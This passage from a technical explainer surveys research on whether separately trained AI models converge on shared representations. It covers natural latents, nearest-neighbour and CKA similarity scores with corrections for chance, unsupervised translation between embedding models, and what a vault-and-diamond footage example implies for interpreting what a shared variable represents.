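There may also be no natural latent. Suppose $X_1$ is a fair coin flip and $X_2$ is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. All four combinations of results can occur, so any quantity that we can calculate with certainty from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone must be a constant. A constant doesn't explain why $X_1$ and $X_2$ usually match.

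Undetectable tampering is a harder problem for the vault because it makes the footage look the same whether or not the diamond is there. No part of the footage then determines whether the diamond is there, so its presence is not a natural latent over the footage. It might be a natural latent over other observations, such as readings from sensors that the thief didn't touch. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and that translation could be as long as the one the complexity penalty rejects.

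### Whether trained models share their neighbours

Separately trained models may come to use similar concepts, though nothing guarantees it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It suggests that each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for models that can do many tasks.

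Since each network has its own coordinates, Huh and colleagues compared *nearest neighbours* instead of individual activations. They gave two models the same items, found each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, and measured the average share of neighbours that the two models had in common. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change this score. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model an image and the language model its caption. On a set of Wikipedia images and captions, better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were more alike.

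The score depends on the number of items to choose from. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with larger sets. With $k = 10$, a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their neighbours in a set of 1,024 pairs, but 0.8% in a set of 15 million. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of the small set but less than a millionth of the large one, so the same $k$ tests much finer distinctions. For a photograph of a car, the vision model may find cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same make. When they kept $k$ at 1% of the set, the overlap stayed stable.

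The larger sets alone don't explain the fall, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. They also tested 55 language models and found that the earlier trend doesn't continue in recent ones when ability is measured with reasoning benchmarks, though it partly continues with two of the older measures of language ability.

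### Correcting for chance

Other scores, including *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), one of the most common, compare all the distances between items, not just which items are close. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA can rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. One reason is that unrelated activations get a higher CKA when they have more dimensions. Another is that researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

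Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and recalculating the best match many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, a raw score $s$ above $\tau$ becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

The correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

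Shared neighbours are both local and independent of exact distances, so this comparison changes two things at once. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by linking all the items into a *minimum spanning tree*, the network with the smallest total length that connects them all. The overlap between two models' trees also grew with model size after the correction, and it weakened when matching links had to have similar lengths too. The paper took this as convergence on a global scale. But a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that these made up about 88% of the links the trees shared, so the tree score mostly measures the same thing as the shared-neighbour score with $k = 1$.

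Shi and colleagues also showed that correcting for chance can reverse a trend. For example, if a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold $\tau$ of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.34 with a threshold of 0.27, the raw score rises with size but the corrected score falls from 0.125 to 0.096. The layers whose activations vary in the most dimensions tend to set the threshold, and these may not be the layers that match best. The table shows how consistently each score rises with the size of the language model, from 1 (always rises) to −1 (always falls).

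| Language models | Score | Change in method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | CKA, best layers | correct for chance | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | CKA, best layers | correct for chance | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BLOOMZ | CKA, middle layers | stop clipping extreme activations | 0.70 | −1.00 |
| BLOOMZ | shared neighbours, middle layers | stop clipping extreme activations | 0.84 | −0.92 |

The LLaMA figures come from only three model sizes, so they are weak evidence about larger models. But they do show that the sign of a trend can depend on the method, and the BLOOMZ figures show the same for the neighbour score that had survived the correction. When Shi and colleagues kept the original clipping and compared fixed layers, the trend in CKA had the same sign before and after correction in all four families they tested. It is therefore still unclear whether models also converge on distances.

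### Translation without a dictionary

Similarity scores need paired items, such as an image and its caption. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attempted a harder test in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They trained a network to translate one model's *embeddings* (vectors that represent whole texts) into another's, without showing it the same text embedded by both models. The training mainly required that translated vectors be hard to tell apart from the second model's real ones, that translating a vector there and back restore the original, and that similarities between texts stay the same.

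To test a translated vector, the researchers looked for its closest match among the second model's embeddings of 8,192 texts. The match was the right text 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Three of the five models shared an underlying architecture, and pairs of these nearly always matched correctly without translation. For the other pairs, untranslated vectors almost never matched correctly, so the high accuracy after translation is good evidence that the models arrange texts similarly enough to translate between them without a dictionary.

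The method was less reliable outside these conditions. Accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% on medical records, and from 0% to 72% for translations to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues used the best of several runs. Their hypothesis covers only models with the same objective and type of data, which a person and a video predictor don't share.

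A successful translation also doesn't establish what the shared representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures behind the Platonic hypothesis cannot solve philosophers' *disjunction problem*. If a variable is active both for real diamonds and for convincing pictures of them, it could represent "diamond" or "diamond or convincing picture". If two predictors represented only how the footage looks, they could agree perfectly and we could translate between them without error, but neither would have a variable for whether the diamond is in the vault.
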